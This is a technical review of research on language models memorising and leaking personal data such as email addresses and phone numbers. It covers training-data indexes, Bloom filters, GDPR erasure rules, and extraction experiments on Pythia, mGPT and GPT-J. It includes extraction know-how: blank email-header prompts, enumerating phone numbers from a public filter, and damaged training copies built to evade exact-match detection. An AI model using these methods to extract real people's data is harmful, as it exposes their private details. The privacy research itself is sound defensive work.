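| Count a 10-character string | 0.11 s | 0.40 s | 0.35 s |
| Count a 50-character string | 0.39 s | 1.74 s | 1.06 s |
| Count a 1,000-character string | 4.8 s | 25.5 s | 8.0 s |
| Retrieve 100 characters of text | 0.73 s | 1.99 s | 1.33 s |
| Retrieve 3,000 characters of text | 1.86 s | 4.46 s | 3.33 s |

Counting the occurrences of an address as long as Marwick's would take well under two seconds in any of these corpora. That is fast enough for an audit or for confirming an occasional Bloom filter match, but slow for checking every output.

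The compressed index has a clear advantage for personal data because it works on raw characters, so it doesn't miss an address that the tokeniser split differently, as infini-gram can. The search is still case-sensitive and exact. The index also cannot efficiently find two strings near each other, so a developer checking whether a phone number occurs close to Marwick's name would have to retrieve each match and read the text around it.

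### What an outsider could learn from the index

An index built to protect people's privacy can also expose their personal data. Anyone who can search the full text for Marwick's name can find her address without prompting a model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make personal data in the training text easier to find, and Xu and colleagues warn that documents retrieved with their system may contain sensitive information. Compressing the index does not protect the data, because the program can reconstruct the original text from the index one character at a time.

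A Bloom filter reveals less than a searchable copy of the training data because it contains no text. Marone and Van Durme see this as a reason to publish one, since a company could let people check its training data without releasing it. People could also download the filter and look up their own phone numbers without sending them to anyone. But Marone and Van Durme caution that hashing gives weak protection when an attacker can list all the possible strings. Listing them all is impractical for 50-character tiles but easy for phone numbers.

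There are at most ten billion ten-digit numbers, so an attacker making a million lookups per second, a plausible speed for one computer, could test them all in under three hours. If the filter held the Pile's roughly 1.28 million phone-like strings and had an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the search would return those strings plus about ten million false positives, so only about one result in nine would be real. At an error rate of 1 in a million, there would be only about 10,000 false positives, and over 99% of the results would be real. Making the filter more accurate therefore makes it easier to extract the phone numbers, although the search doesn't reveal whose they are.

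A developer can reduce the risk of keeping a searchable copy by mixing a secret key into the filter's hash functions, which makes a stolen copy of the filter useless without the key. The key does not help if outsiders can send unlimited queries to the filter. A filter of personal data is therefore safest as an internal tool, but then the public cannot use it to check the developer's claims.

### Erasure and retention

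A standard Bloom filter does not support deletion because entries can share bits. In the 16-bit example, Marwick's address and her colleague's share bit 7. If the developer reset Marwick's three bits to 0, a lookup would wrongly report her colleague's address as absent. To remove an entry, the developer has to rebuild the filter from the remaining strings or use a variant that replaces each bit with a small counter. With four-bit counters, the 46 MB filter would grow to about 184 MB.

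Infini-gram's method of subtracting the counts of removed documents leaves their text in the original index and adds another copy in a second index. Erasing the text requires rebuilding the affected shard. In infini-gram mini, a shard of about 650 GB took 12 to 19 hours to build, so a developer would probably process deletion requests in batches.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, including access and, in certain cases, erasure. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, addressed how the GDPR applies to AI models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The opinion does not discuss corpus indexes, but some of its reasoning applies to them. It states that information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it. To decide whether a model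 is anonymous, authorities should consider the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify people, including the cost and time involved. By that standard, a compressed index of web text is clearly personal data, and a public Bloom filter would be difficult to call anonymous if someone could extract its phone numbers in an afternoon. The opinion also distinguishes between models open to the public and those that only employees can use, which suggests that restricting access to an index would count in a developer's favour.

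The French authority, CNIL, gives more practical guidance in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), which applies these rights to training datasets and to models that are not anonymous. CNIL mentions indexing the training data as one way to find a person's details when they ask for access, but does not require it. If the developer still has the data, CNIL suggests finding the person there first and then testing whether the model memorised their details. The EDPB lists, as a possible safeguard, a procedure for people to report regurgitation so that the developer can reproduce it. An index would help with both tasks.

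According to CNIL, a developer who cannot identify the people in a dataset does not have to retain it just to answer their requests. The law firm Baker Botts reports in *CNIL published recommendations on application of GDPR to artificial intelligence* that CNIL rules out indefinite storage but accepts that audits can justify a longer period with stronger security. Checking outputs for copied personal data resembles an audit, so a developer could reasonably argue for keeping an index while the model is in use. The argument is stronger for a small keyed filter than for a full copy of the web text, because the filter allows the same check with much less personal data.

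Publishing an index makes erasure harder still, because a developer can update a search service but cannot recall a filter that thousands of people have downloaded. Under the GDPR, a developer who erases someone's data must also notify everyone who received it, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. CNIL recommends sharing data through a controlled interface where possible, or at least logging downloads.

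Erasing personal data from the index can also stop the check from detecting it. CNIL allows one month to answer an erasure request, or three in complex cases. A developer can rebuild an index in that time, but retraining a large model may take longer or cost too much. If the developer removes Marwick's address from the index but leaves the model unchanged, the model may still output the address, and the lookup will no longer find a match. Where retraining is disproportionate, CNIL recommends filtering the outputs, preferably with general rules that detect and mask personal data rather than a blacklist of people who have exercised their rights. The developer could keep a keyed hash of Marwick's address so that the lookup still works, but that would amount to a blacklist. CNIL accepts a blacklist only as a fallback, and expects the developer to secure it and assess whether its effect on outputs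 could reveal who is on it.

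## Measurements on models whose training data is open: hit rates, chance and cues

Most companies keep their training data private, so measurements of how often models copy personal data come largely from research models with public data. Two studies from 2026 used the same basic test, prompting a model with the text that precedes an email address in its training data and checking whether it continued with the exact address. The largest model that Subramani and colleagues tested did so for 19.6% of addresses, and the largest that Luo and colleagues tested did so for 1.08%. Subramani and colleagues conclude that models memorise personal data on a large scale, while Luo and colleagues conclude that models mostly infer the details from clues in the prompt.

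### Finding real personal data in the Pile

To locate personal data in the Pile, Subramani and colleagues wrote four detectors: one for email addresses, one for IP addresses, and two for US or Canadian phone numbers, with and without the country code +1. The phone detectors look for ten digits in the usual grouping. To exclude other kinds of number, they reject a candidate if a word such as "isbn", "patent" or "serial" occurs in the 20 characters before it, if too few letters precede it, if its area code doesn't exist, or if it is a placeholder such as 1234567890.

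The researchers then checked 1,750 detections by hand, 250 from each of their own four detectors and 750 from three older detectors in the toolkit that accompanies *What's In My Big Data?* (2023). They did not hire annotators, because that would have shown the personal data to more people. Of the 1,000 detections from their own detectors, 483 were real personal data, and these became the test set for the memorisation experiment.

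The share of detections that are real is called precision. Multiplying each detector's precision by its total number of detections gives an estimate of how much real personal data it found in the whole corpus:

| Type | Detections in the Pile | Expected to be real | Test items | Reproduced exactly by Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 16,389,977 | 12,623,478 (77%) | 214 | 42 (19.6%) |
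| IP address | 7,801,628 | 4,411,309 (57%) | 127 | 18 (14.2%) |
| Phone number | 1,275,862 | 278,332 (22%) | 61 | 2 (3.3%) |
| Phone number with +1 | 172,326 | 28,987 (17%) | 81 | 4 (4.9%) |

The counts in the last two columns follow from the percentages that Subramani and colleagues published.

Nearly four in five strings that the detector flagged as phone numbers were something else, even after filtering. The team added a rule for 2147483647, a programming constant that resembles a Dallas phone number, but part numbers and database entries can still pass the checks. If a developer stored every detection in a Bloom filter, most of the phone-number entries would therefore identify nobody, and each of those could later cause a false alarm.

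The older detectors did worse. Almost none of the phone numbers they flagged were real, and they could not recognise numbers with a country code. According to Subramani and colleagues, the Allen Institute used these detectors to filter personal data out of Dolma, the corpus behind its early OLMo models. This was one reason to run the experiment on the Pile, since a test on OLMo would partly have measured the filter's effect.

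The hand check did not measure how much personal data the detectors missed, so the figure of 278,332 real phone numbers is probably too low. The total also includes repeats, so a phone number that appears on 50 pages adds 50 to it.

### How often Pythia completes a personal detail

Pythia is a family of models of different sizes, all trained on the Pile. For each of the 483 items, Subramani and colleagues gave the model up to 80 tokens of the text preceding it in the original document. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so each prompt has only one possible output. The 6.9-billion-parameter version reproduced 66 items exactly, or 13.6%.

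That overall figure depends on the mix of items. Email addresses make up 44% of the test set but 73% of the real personal data that the detectors found. Weighting each type by its expected frequency in the Pile would give an overall rate of about 18%. The rate for phone numbers is very uncertain because it comes from two successes in 61 attempts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 11%.

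Larger models generally copied more. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7% of all items and 2.3% of email addresses. The rate for email addresses rose to 12.6% at one billion parameters and 19.6% at 2.8 billion, then stayed there at 6.9 billion. Phone numbers showed no clear trend, which is unsurprising given how few the models reproduced.

To give partial credit for outputs that are nearly right, Subramani and colleagues defined a measure called ParrotScore:

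ParrotScore = 1 − (edit distance between output and target) / (length of target)

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. If the output is longer than the target, the program compares the target with every stretch of the output that has the same length and keeps the best score. A score of 1 means an exact copy, and a score of 0 means no overlap.

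Suppose the target is ilse.marwick@harrowgate.example, which has 31 characters. If the model misses one letter, the ParrotScore is 30/31, or 0.97. The output info@harrowgate.example has an edit distance of 11 and still scores 0.65, although it reveals nothing about Marwick. A ten-digit phone number with one wrong digit scores 0.9, but it may be a stranger's number. A high average ParrotScore can therefore reflect familiar domains and formats as well as memorised details.

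When the researchers shortened the prompts to ten tokens, the 6.9-billion-parameter model still had an average ParrotScore of 0.34. They take this as evidence that even short prompts can draw out memorised data. However, they did not score the model on personal details from outside the Pile, so it is unclear how much of the 0.34 it could have scored by guessing. The average also changed little between the middle and the end of training.

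Scores for the parts of each detail have the same problem. Pythia-6.9B produced the correct domain for 31% of email addresses and the correct username for 26%. It got the area code right for 12 of the 61 phone numbers, but the whole number for only two. Subramani and colleagues point out that an area code can reveal roughly where someone lives. But a model can also infer the area code from a city named in the prompt.

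### Measuring how much the prompt gives away

Luo and colleagues designed their study around this possibility. They tested mGPT, a family of multilingual models trained on the public web corpus mC4, in 32 languages. They searched mC4 for pages that contained both an email address and a phone number, and kept mainly those that named exactly one person. Each prompt was the 100 tokens before the email address or phone number, and the model generated up to 15 tokens, again with greedy decoding.

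The 13-billion-parameter model reproduced 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). As with Pythia, the rates were lower for smaller models. The 1.3-billion-parameter model reproduced 0.75% of the email addresses and 0.19% of the phone numbers, and the 560-million-parameter model reproduced 0.23% and 0.03%.

For every test item, they then calculated how much of the answer was already in the prompt:

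cue = (longest run of characters shared by prompt and target) / (length of target)

Before comparing the two strings, the program converts them to lower case and removes spaces and punctuation. For an email address, it calculates separate cues for the username and the domain, leaving out the ending such as ".com", and averages the two cues, weighted by length. For a phone number, it compares only the digits.

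If a prompt contains "Ilse Marwick, curator, Harrowgate Botanical Trust", it includes both "ilsemarwick" and "harrowgate", so her address has a cue of 1. The prompt "For seed orders, contact Marwick at" shares only seven of the 11 letters in the username and two of the ten in the domain, so the cue is 9/21, or 0.43. A phone number can have a high cue when a fax number precedes it. For example, if the prompt contains the fax number 020 7946 0144, it already has ten of the 11 digits of the phone number 020 7946 0143 in order, which gives a cue of 0.91.

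The email addresses that the 13B model reproduced had an average cue of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When Luo and colleagues counted only email addresses with a cue below 0.5, the hit rate fell almost to zero. The average among the missed addresses suggests that a large share of the test addresses were below 0.5, so the rate did not fall simply because few addresses were left.

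The pattern was even clearer for phone numbers. Half of the 118 hits were in French, where the researchers found many near-identical numbers, and a manual check showed that many prompts contained a fax number or extension that differed from the target by one or two digits. The appendix lists a few exceptions: one English phone number with a cue of 0.20, one Swedish number with a cue of 0.33, and one Belarusian email address with no overlap. These are the most likely cases of memorisation in the set, but they are very few among nearly 50,000 items of each type.

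The team also tried short prompts that did not use the original text. Some gave only a person's name, such as "The email of Ilse Marwick is", while others added the person's phone number when asking for the email address, or the email address when asking for the phone number. With the 13B model, about 0.06% of the prompts for an email address produced the right one, and more than four-fifths of those correct answers were Gmail addresses whose usernames closely matched the name. Only three of these addresses were also among the 527 that the model had completed from the original text. The few phone numbers that the models recovered were all Russian, and in every case the prompt included the person's email address, which contained the digits.

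Limiting cues gives a conservative estimate of memorisation. Almost any page that lists Marwick's address also gives her name and employer, so her address would fail the test even if the model had memorised it. The researchers' selection of pages may also have strengthened the cues. When a page named several people, they kept it only if one name clearly belonged to the address, for instance because it matched the username. The formula also misses some kinds of guess, since "gmail" is easy to predict even when those letters are not in the prompt.

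The cause matters when a developer chooses a remedy. Removing a staff page before training could prevent the model from copying Marwick's address, but it would make no difference if the model built the address from her name and employer. A stranger would receive the same working address in either case.

### Comparing seen and unseen addresses

A more direct way to separate copying from guessing is to run the same test on addresses that were not in the training data. Luo and colleagues collected 16,826 held-out examples in the same way as their main set, and removed any whose email address also occurred in the training set. At every cue level, the model completed unseen addresses almost as often as seen ones. The probability it assigned to the correct address also rose with the cue level in the same way for both groups.

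This is stronger evidence than the low-cue result because it also covers addresses with high cues. If the model had memorised many addresses like Marwick's, it should have completed them more often than unseen addresses that were equally easy to guess. The comparison could still miss a small effect. If both groups had a hit rate of about 1%, a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would be within sampling error. In the main set, a difference that small could account for up to about 90 of the 527 hits.

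Cooper and colleagues formalize this comparison as a "calibrated memorization rate", which is the share of training passages that pass a test minus the share of comparable unseen passages that pass it. For the ten-token Wikipedia continuations described earlier, the rate is 7.54% minus 1.84%, or 5.7%. For the mGPT email addresses, it would be close to zero.

They also describe how to test a single string. The developer collects unseen strings of the same kind, gives each one the same kind of prompt, and calculates the probability that the model produces it. The string under test counts as memorised only if its probability is higher than nearly all of theirs. For example, with 999 unseen addresses and a tolerated false-positive rate of 1%, Marwick's address would need to be more probable than the tenth most probable unseen address. The number of unseen strings limits how strict the test can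 be. The developer would need at least 99,999 unseen strings to claim a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

The unseen strings must resemble the training strings in source, format and length. Comparing Marwick's address with random usernames would be misleading, because the model can guess her address much more easily. The unseen strings must also be absent from the training data. Luo and colleagues removed addresses that occurred in the training set, but exact matching could have missed an address that the corpus contained in another format. A few such addresses would raise the baseline and make the estimate of memorisation too low.

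The advantage of this method over a limit on cues is that no prompt needs to be excluded. If a prompt gives the answer away, the model also does well on unseen addresses, and the comparison accounts for that.

### Personal data that models generate without a name in the prompt

In the tests so far, researchers asked a model to complete a particular person's details. Luo and colleagues also used prompts that didn't specify a person, such as "Please list some personal email addresses." They generated 20,000 outputs of 256 tokens for each language and type of data, or about 328 million tokens across all of them. Each token was chosen at random from the 40 most probable.

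The team reports that 140 of the email addresses generated by the 13B model (0.29%) were real, as were 2,074 of the phone numbers (0.28%). These counts imply that the model generated roughly 48,000 addresses and 740,000 numbers without starting from a particular person's name. None of the real addresses or numbers were among those it had completed in the earlier tests. The team concludes that free generation is not a meaningful privacy threat in practice.

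Models trained on the Pile gave higher rates. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tested seven of them and checked the outputs against the Enron emails, a public part of the Pile with about half a million messages from the collapsed energy company. One type of prompt was an email header with the "From:", "To:" and "Subject:" fields left blank. GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, produced an average of 4,963 distinct email addresses per run of 5,000 such prompts, of which 374 (7.5%) were in the Enron data.

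The prompt probably explains part of the difference. A blank header looks like the start of an Enron email, but a request for a list of addresses resembles little in the training data of a model that has not learned to follow instructions. When Makhlouf and colleagues replaced the blank headers with sentences such as "please send an email to", GPT-J's average fell from 374 real addresses to 114. Blank headers worked about as well as the opening words of real Enron emails, which produced 413.

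They also measured the effect of repetition, combining the results of all 63 runs. The models produced three of 1,806 email addresses that occurred once in the Enron part of the Pile (0.2%), and 1,191 of 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times (26.9%). The rate for phone numbers rose similarly, from 1.4% to 26.3%. Addresses often recur because they are part of a signature that email programs copy into every reply. A test set with many such addresses will give a much higher rate than one with addresses from single web pages.

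The models may not have memorised all of these addresses individually. As Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge, a model that has learned the form first.last@enron.com can combine it with a common name and produce a real employee's address. They did not test how often the models produced the addresses of comparable people outside the data. On the other hand, they checked only Enron data, so they would have missed any real address from elsewhere in the Pile.

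Their results also show what a lookup adds to a pattern detector. Given prompts like "please send an email to", the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model produced an average of 1,632 distinct strings per run that looked like email addresses, but only 27 were in the Enron data. Of 939 strings that looked like phone numbers, 15 were in the data. Counting every string in the right format as a leak would have overstated the verified number about sixtyfold.

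### How often would an invented phone number match?

Some matches between generated phone numbers and the training data will be coincidences. The earlier estimate of one match in 7,800 tries counted every phone-like string in the Pile and every possible combination of ten digits. The hand-checked sample allows a better estimate.

In the North American system, neither the three-digit area code nor the three digits after it can begin with 0 or 1. There are 800 possibilities for each of these groups and 10,000 for the last four digits:

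800 × 800 × 10,000 = 6.4 billion valid numbers

If the Pile contains about 278,000 real numbers, a random valid number matches one of them about once in 23,000 tries:

6.4 billion / 278,332 ≈ 23,000

In a million invented numbers, about 43 would match a real one by chance.

A text search would report more matches than this, because it also matches part numbers that have the same digits as a phone number. Against all 1.28 million strings that the detector flagged, a random valid number would match about once in 5,000 tries. This estimate, like the earlier one, assumes that no number repeats in the Pile and that the model generates every valid number with equal probability. Some area codes are not in use, so a model that avoids them draws from a smaller pool and matches more often.

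The rate for the Pile does not apply to other collections. The Enron data contains 27,262 verified phone numbers, so a random valid number would match one of them about once in 235,000 tries. At that rate, 939 random numbers would produce a match in only about one run in 250, so chance cannot explain GPT-Neo's 15 matches among 939 numbers.

For mGPT, the chance rate is harder to work out because the phone numbers come from many countries with different formats. Danish phone numbers have eight digits, so at most 100 million exist. If mC4 contained 280,000 different Danish numbers, random guesses would match 0.28% of the time, the same rate that Luo and colleagues measured across all languages. They do not report how many phone numbers mC4 contains for each country, so readers cannot tell how many of the 2,074 matches were coincidences.

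Even a correct count for each country would not be enough, because models do not guess every number equally often. Suppose all the numbers at one company begin with the same six digits, and 2,000 of the 10,000 possible endings are in the training data. A model that had learned only the shared digits and guessed the last four at random would produce one of those 2,000 numbers one time in five, without having memorised any employee's number. This could account for some of the Enron matches.

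A developer can avoid these assumptions by measuring the baseline with the model's own outputs. This requires a second set of real phone numbers that were not in the training data, with the same size and mix of area codes and companies as the training set. The developer then looks up the same outputs in both sets. If 2,000 outputs matched the training numbers and 1,900 matched the unseen ones, nearly all the matches with the training numbers would be coincidences or good guesses.

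The same method works for email addresses, which have no fixed pool of valid strings to count. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) describes an experiment in which models produced real Enron addresses but none from a pool of decoys they had never seen, so chance was a poor explanation for the real ones. Such a result is stronger evidence when the decoys closely resemble the real addresses, so a decoy in the form first.last@enron.com is a much stricter test than one with a random username.

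### Why the two studies report such different rates

The completion rate for email addresses was 18 times higher in the Pythia study than in the mGPT study. Luo and colleagues also ran their test on GPT-J with Enron addresses, which helps narrow down the reasons:

| | Pythia-6.9B | mGPT-13B | GPT-J-6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Subramani and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
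| Training data | the Pile | mC4 | the Pile |
| Source of test addresses | all parts of the Pile | web pages in 32 languages | Enron emails |
| Addresses tested | 214 | about 48,800 | about 35,000 |
| Completed exactly | 19.6% | 1.08% | 0.95% |
| Average cue, hits and misses | not measured | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.77 and 0.55 |

GPT-J is close to Pythia-6.9B in size and was trained on the same corpus, but its rate was almost as low as mGPT's. Therefore, neither model size nor the choice of corpus is likely to explain most of the gap.

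Language does not explain it either. In English, mGPT-13B completed 21 of about 2,000 email addresses, about 1%, the same as its overall rate. Swedish and Finnish had the highest rates, at a little over 3%. Language can have a larger effect on other kinds of text. In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) trained small models further on 10,000 medical sentences in each of four languages. With five-word prompts, they extracted more than 8,000 different stretches of text in Italian but fewer than 1,000 in English. But they started from a different model for each language, so language may not have caused the whole difference.

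The choice of test addresses is a more likely explanation. Subramani and colleagues sampled detections at random, not distinct addresses, so within each type of source, an address that occurs 1,000 times was 1,000 times as likely to enter the sample as one that occurs once. A contact address in a software licence, for example, may appear in thousands of files, and a model could easily learn it. The pages that Luo and colleagues chose, which mostly named one person, probably contained fewer such addresses.

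In the Enron data, addresses that occur at least 50 times make up 5% of distinct addresses but at least 15% of all occurrences, and models produced them far more often than rare addresses. Neither Subramani and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues break down their completion rates by repetition, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to repetition.

The 15-token limit on mGPT's outputs may also have lowered its rate a little, because a long email address with an unusual username could exceed it. Prompt length has the opposite effect, since Luo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens of context, Subramani and colleagues gave at most 80, and Pythia's scores rose with longer prompts.

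Both studies could therefore be right about their own hit rates, but they interpret the hits differently. Subramani and colleagues count every exact completion as memorised, while Luo and colleagues attribute most completions to cues. For mGPT, the comparison with unseen addresses supports Luo and colleagues' interpretation. Nobody has published the same comparison for the 66 details that Pythia completed, and the mGPT result does not show that Pythia's completions also came from cues.

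Pythia-6.9B completed 18 of 127 IP addresses. This is the hardest part of the Pythia result to explain through names and employers, because an IP address is not built from either. Some of the 18 could still be easy guesses. A server log may repeat an address on every line, so that the prompt already contains it, and technical manuals often use a few standard addresses, such as 192.168.1.1. The published rules for the detector do not exclude such addresses, although the researchers may have rejected them by hand.

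Both questions would take fairly little work to investigate. The test set has only 483 items, so a researcher with access to it could calculate the cue for each one, count its occurrences in the Pile with infini-gram's public index, and run the model on similar details from pages published after the Pile. If most of the 66 completed details had low cues and the model rarely completed the unseen ones, the results would be good evidence that Pythia had memorised personal data. A more conclusive test would be to add or remove personal details before training and compare the resulting models.

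All of these completion rates come from base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, and later training can change the rates. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* took three models of between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions, and trained them further with reinforcement learning on factual questions that contained no personal data. Afterwards, Enron email addresses were easier to extract from all three, although the models' reasoning ability and tendency to refuse requests had changed little. A developer who measured the rate only before this stage, or relied on the usual tests before release, would have missed the increase.

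## Experiments that add or remove text before training

Comparing a model's success at producing seen and unseen email addresses shows the average effect of training, but not why the model produced a particular address. To test that, a researcher would train two models on the same data, except that only the first model's data includes the address, then give both the same prompts. If both models produce, for example, ilse.marwick@harrowgate.example equally often, including it in the training data made no difference, even though a lookup finds a match in the first model's data.

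Studying a finished model cannot replace these experiments, because the possible reasons for an output tend to occur together. A software licence, for example, is predictable and also appears on thousands of pages. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is hard to tell whether a model memorised a sentence because it was simple or because it was repeated. A researcher can separate these effects by choosing at random which texts go into the training data and how often.

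The experiment also has to vary the text whose effect it is meant to measure. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises a study of whether models reproduce books after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. The study compared fine-tuning on an author's real books with fine-tuning on synthetic stories. It did not vary whether the tested book was in the original training data, and training on literary prose might itself have made the model trained on real books better at turning a summary into book-like wording.

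### Removing memorised passages and training again

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing text before full training runs. (This Liu is not the developer of infini-gram.) They first trained models of four sizes on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 25 exactly.

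Next, they deleted the sequences the model had completed from the data and trained a new model of the same size from scratch. Their deletion rule slides a 50-token window across the text and deletes the window if it shares any run of n tokens with one of those sequences. When n is 50, the rule deletes only exact copies, so a copy with one changed comma stays in. When n is 5, the rule also deletes windows that share only a short phrase with a sequence.

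| Model size (parameters) | Sequences deleted | Still completed, n = 50 | n = 20 | n = 10 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 million | 76,648 | 47.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 774 million | 116,270 | 40.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 151,598 | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 175,813 | 40.7% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Share of training text deleted | | 0.05% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 31% |

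After exact deletion, the 1.6-billion-parameter model still completed about 60,700 sequences that no longer existed in full in its training data. A lookup of the output may have failed less than 40% of the time, because the output was only the last 25 tokens of each sequence, and those could survive on a page with a different opening. The columns for smaller n avoid this problem. When n is 20, no 20-token run from a deleted sequence remains, so the 25-token output cannot match in full, yet the models still produced 8% to 10% of the sequences.

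The main reason is near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues picked six of these sequences at random, searched the original data for passages within 20 token edits of each, and found some for all six. One sequence quoted the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. One page in the data had the same text with an ellipsis in place of "speedy and public", and another left out a comma and wrote "State" in lower case.

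Other sequences came from templates. A family-history site uses the same paragraph for every surname, so the model could learn the wording from other pages and copy the surname from the prompt. One prompt contained the rare name "Mienert", so the name's appearance in the completion is not strong evidence of memorisation.

With the strictest rule, most of what remained followed simple patterns, such as multiplication tables, alphabetical lists of US states and repeated headings. The researchers found no case that required more creative generalisation.

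Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-deletion test with a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on 210 billion tokens. They deleted 1,000 sequences that the original model had completed from the training data, and the retrained model still completed 74.4% of them. Many of the memorised texts they found were software licences and other boilerplate, which tend to exist in slightly different versions.

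Liu and colleagues also tracked the original model, which had trained on all 1,000 sequences. It completed the most sequences at the checkpoint used to select them, and fewer at other points in training. A model can therefore fail to complete some sequences by chance, even when none have been deleted. For this reason, the roughly 60% that the retrained models no longer completed probably overestimates the effect of deletion. A fairer baseline would be a second model trained on the full data.

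Choosing n is difficult for personal data. Suppose Marwick's address is eight tokens long and appears on several pages, surrounded by different wording on each. A ten-token rule aimed at the staff page would leave the address on the other pages. A five-token rule would remove it from them too, but could also delete a large part of the corpus. Searching for the address itself is more precise, although the model might still guess it from her name and employer.

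### Learning a text from damaged copies

Liu and colleagues then tested whether they could train a model to reproduce a text without showing it a long run of the original. They chose recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and prepared up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on such copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce a target text word for word.

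This works because different tokens are damaged in each copy, so the model can learn every token from the copies where it is intact. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also generally worked. Splitting the text into short excerpts padded with random tokens mostly failed. Larger models, up to nine billion parameters, generally succeeded more often.

An exact search for the original text would find nothing, even though adding these damaged copies caused the output. The researchers designed the copies to evade detection, but real corpora contain milder versions, such as transcripts with misspellings or missing punctuation.

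Whether a text counts as part of the training data depends on the matching rule. When checking for overlap between test questions and training data, OpenAI used runs of 50 characters for GPT-4, and Meta used runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. Liu and colleagues conclude that no single run length works well. Long runs miss altered copies, and short runs also match ordinary phrases.

### Planting fictional people

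Adding text avoids some of these difficulties, because the researcher can invent details that appear nowhere else. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of models, one on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with extra passages. These passages include biographies of fictional people, with details such as birthplace, university, occupation, email address and a random ID. The researchers randomly assigned each passage to appear between zero and 256 times, and removed 7,540 ordinary documents that matched the added passages.

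An eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens needed only 16 copies of a biography to reach nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt supplied most of the text. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the name. The high figure does not mean that the model would generate almost every email address, because some tests asked it to choose between candidate answers, and some details are easy to infer from others, such as nationality from birthplace. The model also memorised some types of detail better than others, so it could learn one fact from a biography and miss another.

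Memorisation depends on how often a text is repeated relative to the size of the corpus. Wei and colleagues planted the same texts in corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and found that the same number of copies led to weaker memorisation in the larger one. Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens is one per 6.25 billion, and at that density OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion tokens would hold about 740 copies. This comparison is rough because larger models memorised texts after fewer repetitions.

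When a text appears in training also affects how easily it can be extracted. In one-billion-parameter models, memorization of texts added only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while texts added only in the last quarter were easier to extract than those spread throughout. An index counts early and late copies equally, so a developer could interpret the count better with a record of when each document entered training.

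Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of the biographies. At high repetition, the eight-billion-parameter model trained this way answered name-only prompts more accurately than the one trained on identical copies. This makes matches in the surrounding text a less reliable clue for a developer checking outputs. A lookup could still find the email address, but the sentences around it might match nothing, even though training on those biographies caused the output. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a related finding by Sander and colleagues that word-for-word memorisation does not necessarily predict what a person can extract by asking questions.

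Adding only a few copies of a text can have little visible effect on a model. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted conversations that ended in marker tokens and measured how well a statistical test could distinguish them from unseen conversations. Most kinds of marker were clearly detectable only after 16 copies, although rare tokens had some effect after one. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reviews experiments by Huang and colleagues and similarly concludes that word-for-word memorisation usually requires repetition, and that apparent cases after a single exposure are often reconstructions from templates or common patterns.

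Copy counts from fine-tuning are not comparable with those from pretraining, because fine-tuning datasets are smaller and the model is often trained on them several times. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes an experiment that mixed 100 fictional contact records, each appearing one, three or eight times, with 1,000 maths problems. The model was trained on the full dataset six times, so even a record with a single copy was used six times. The paper's method for suppressing memorised text had only a weak effect on heavily duplicated records, and stronger settings reduced accuracy on the maths problems.

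*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses 64 codes planted in synthetic emails, each paired with a fictitious sender. A model cannot guess these codes from the sender's name.

### When one person's data affects another's

The removal test treats each string separately, but strings in the same dataset can affect one another. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia articles, each address only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on the result. They prompted it with 25,000 ten-token snippets of web text and counted the inserted addresses in its outputs. Before fine-tuning, the model had produced none of these addresses from the same prompts.

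To test the effect of adding addresses, Borkar and colleagues built ten datasets containing 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100% of the addresses, with each dataset including all the addresses from the smaller ones. After three passes through the data, the model trained on half the addresses output 57, and the model trained on all of them output 283.

Some of the increase affected people whose addresses had been in the training data from the start. The model trained on the full set revealed about 7.5 times as many addresses from the first 10% as the model trained on that 10% alone. In 41 of the 45 comparisons of this kind, the model trained on more data revealed more of the addresses that were in both models' training data. These results come from sampling each token from the 40 most probable.

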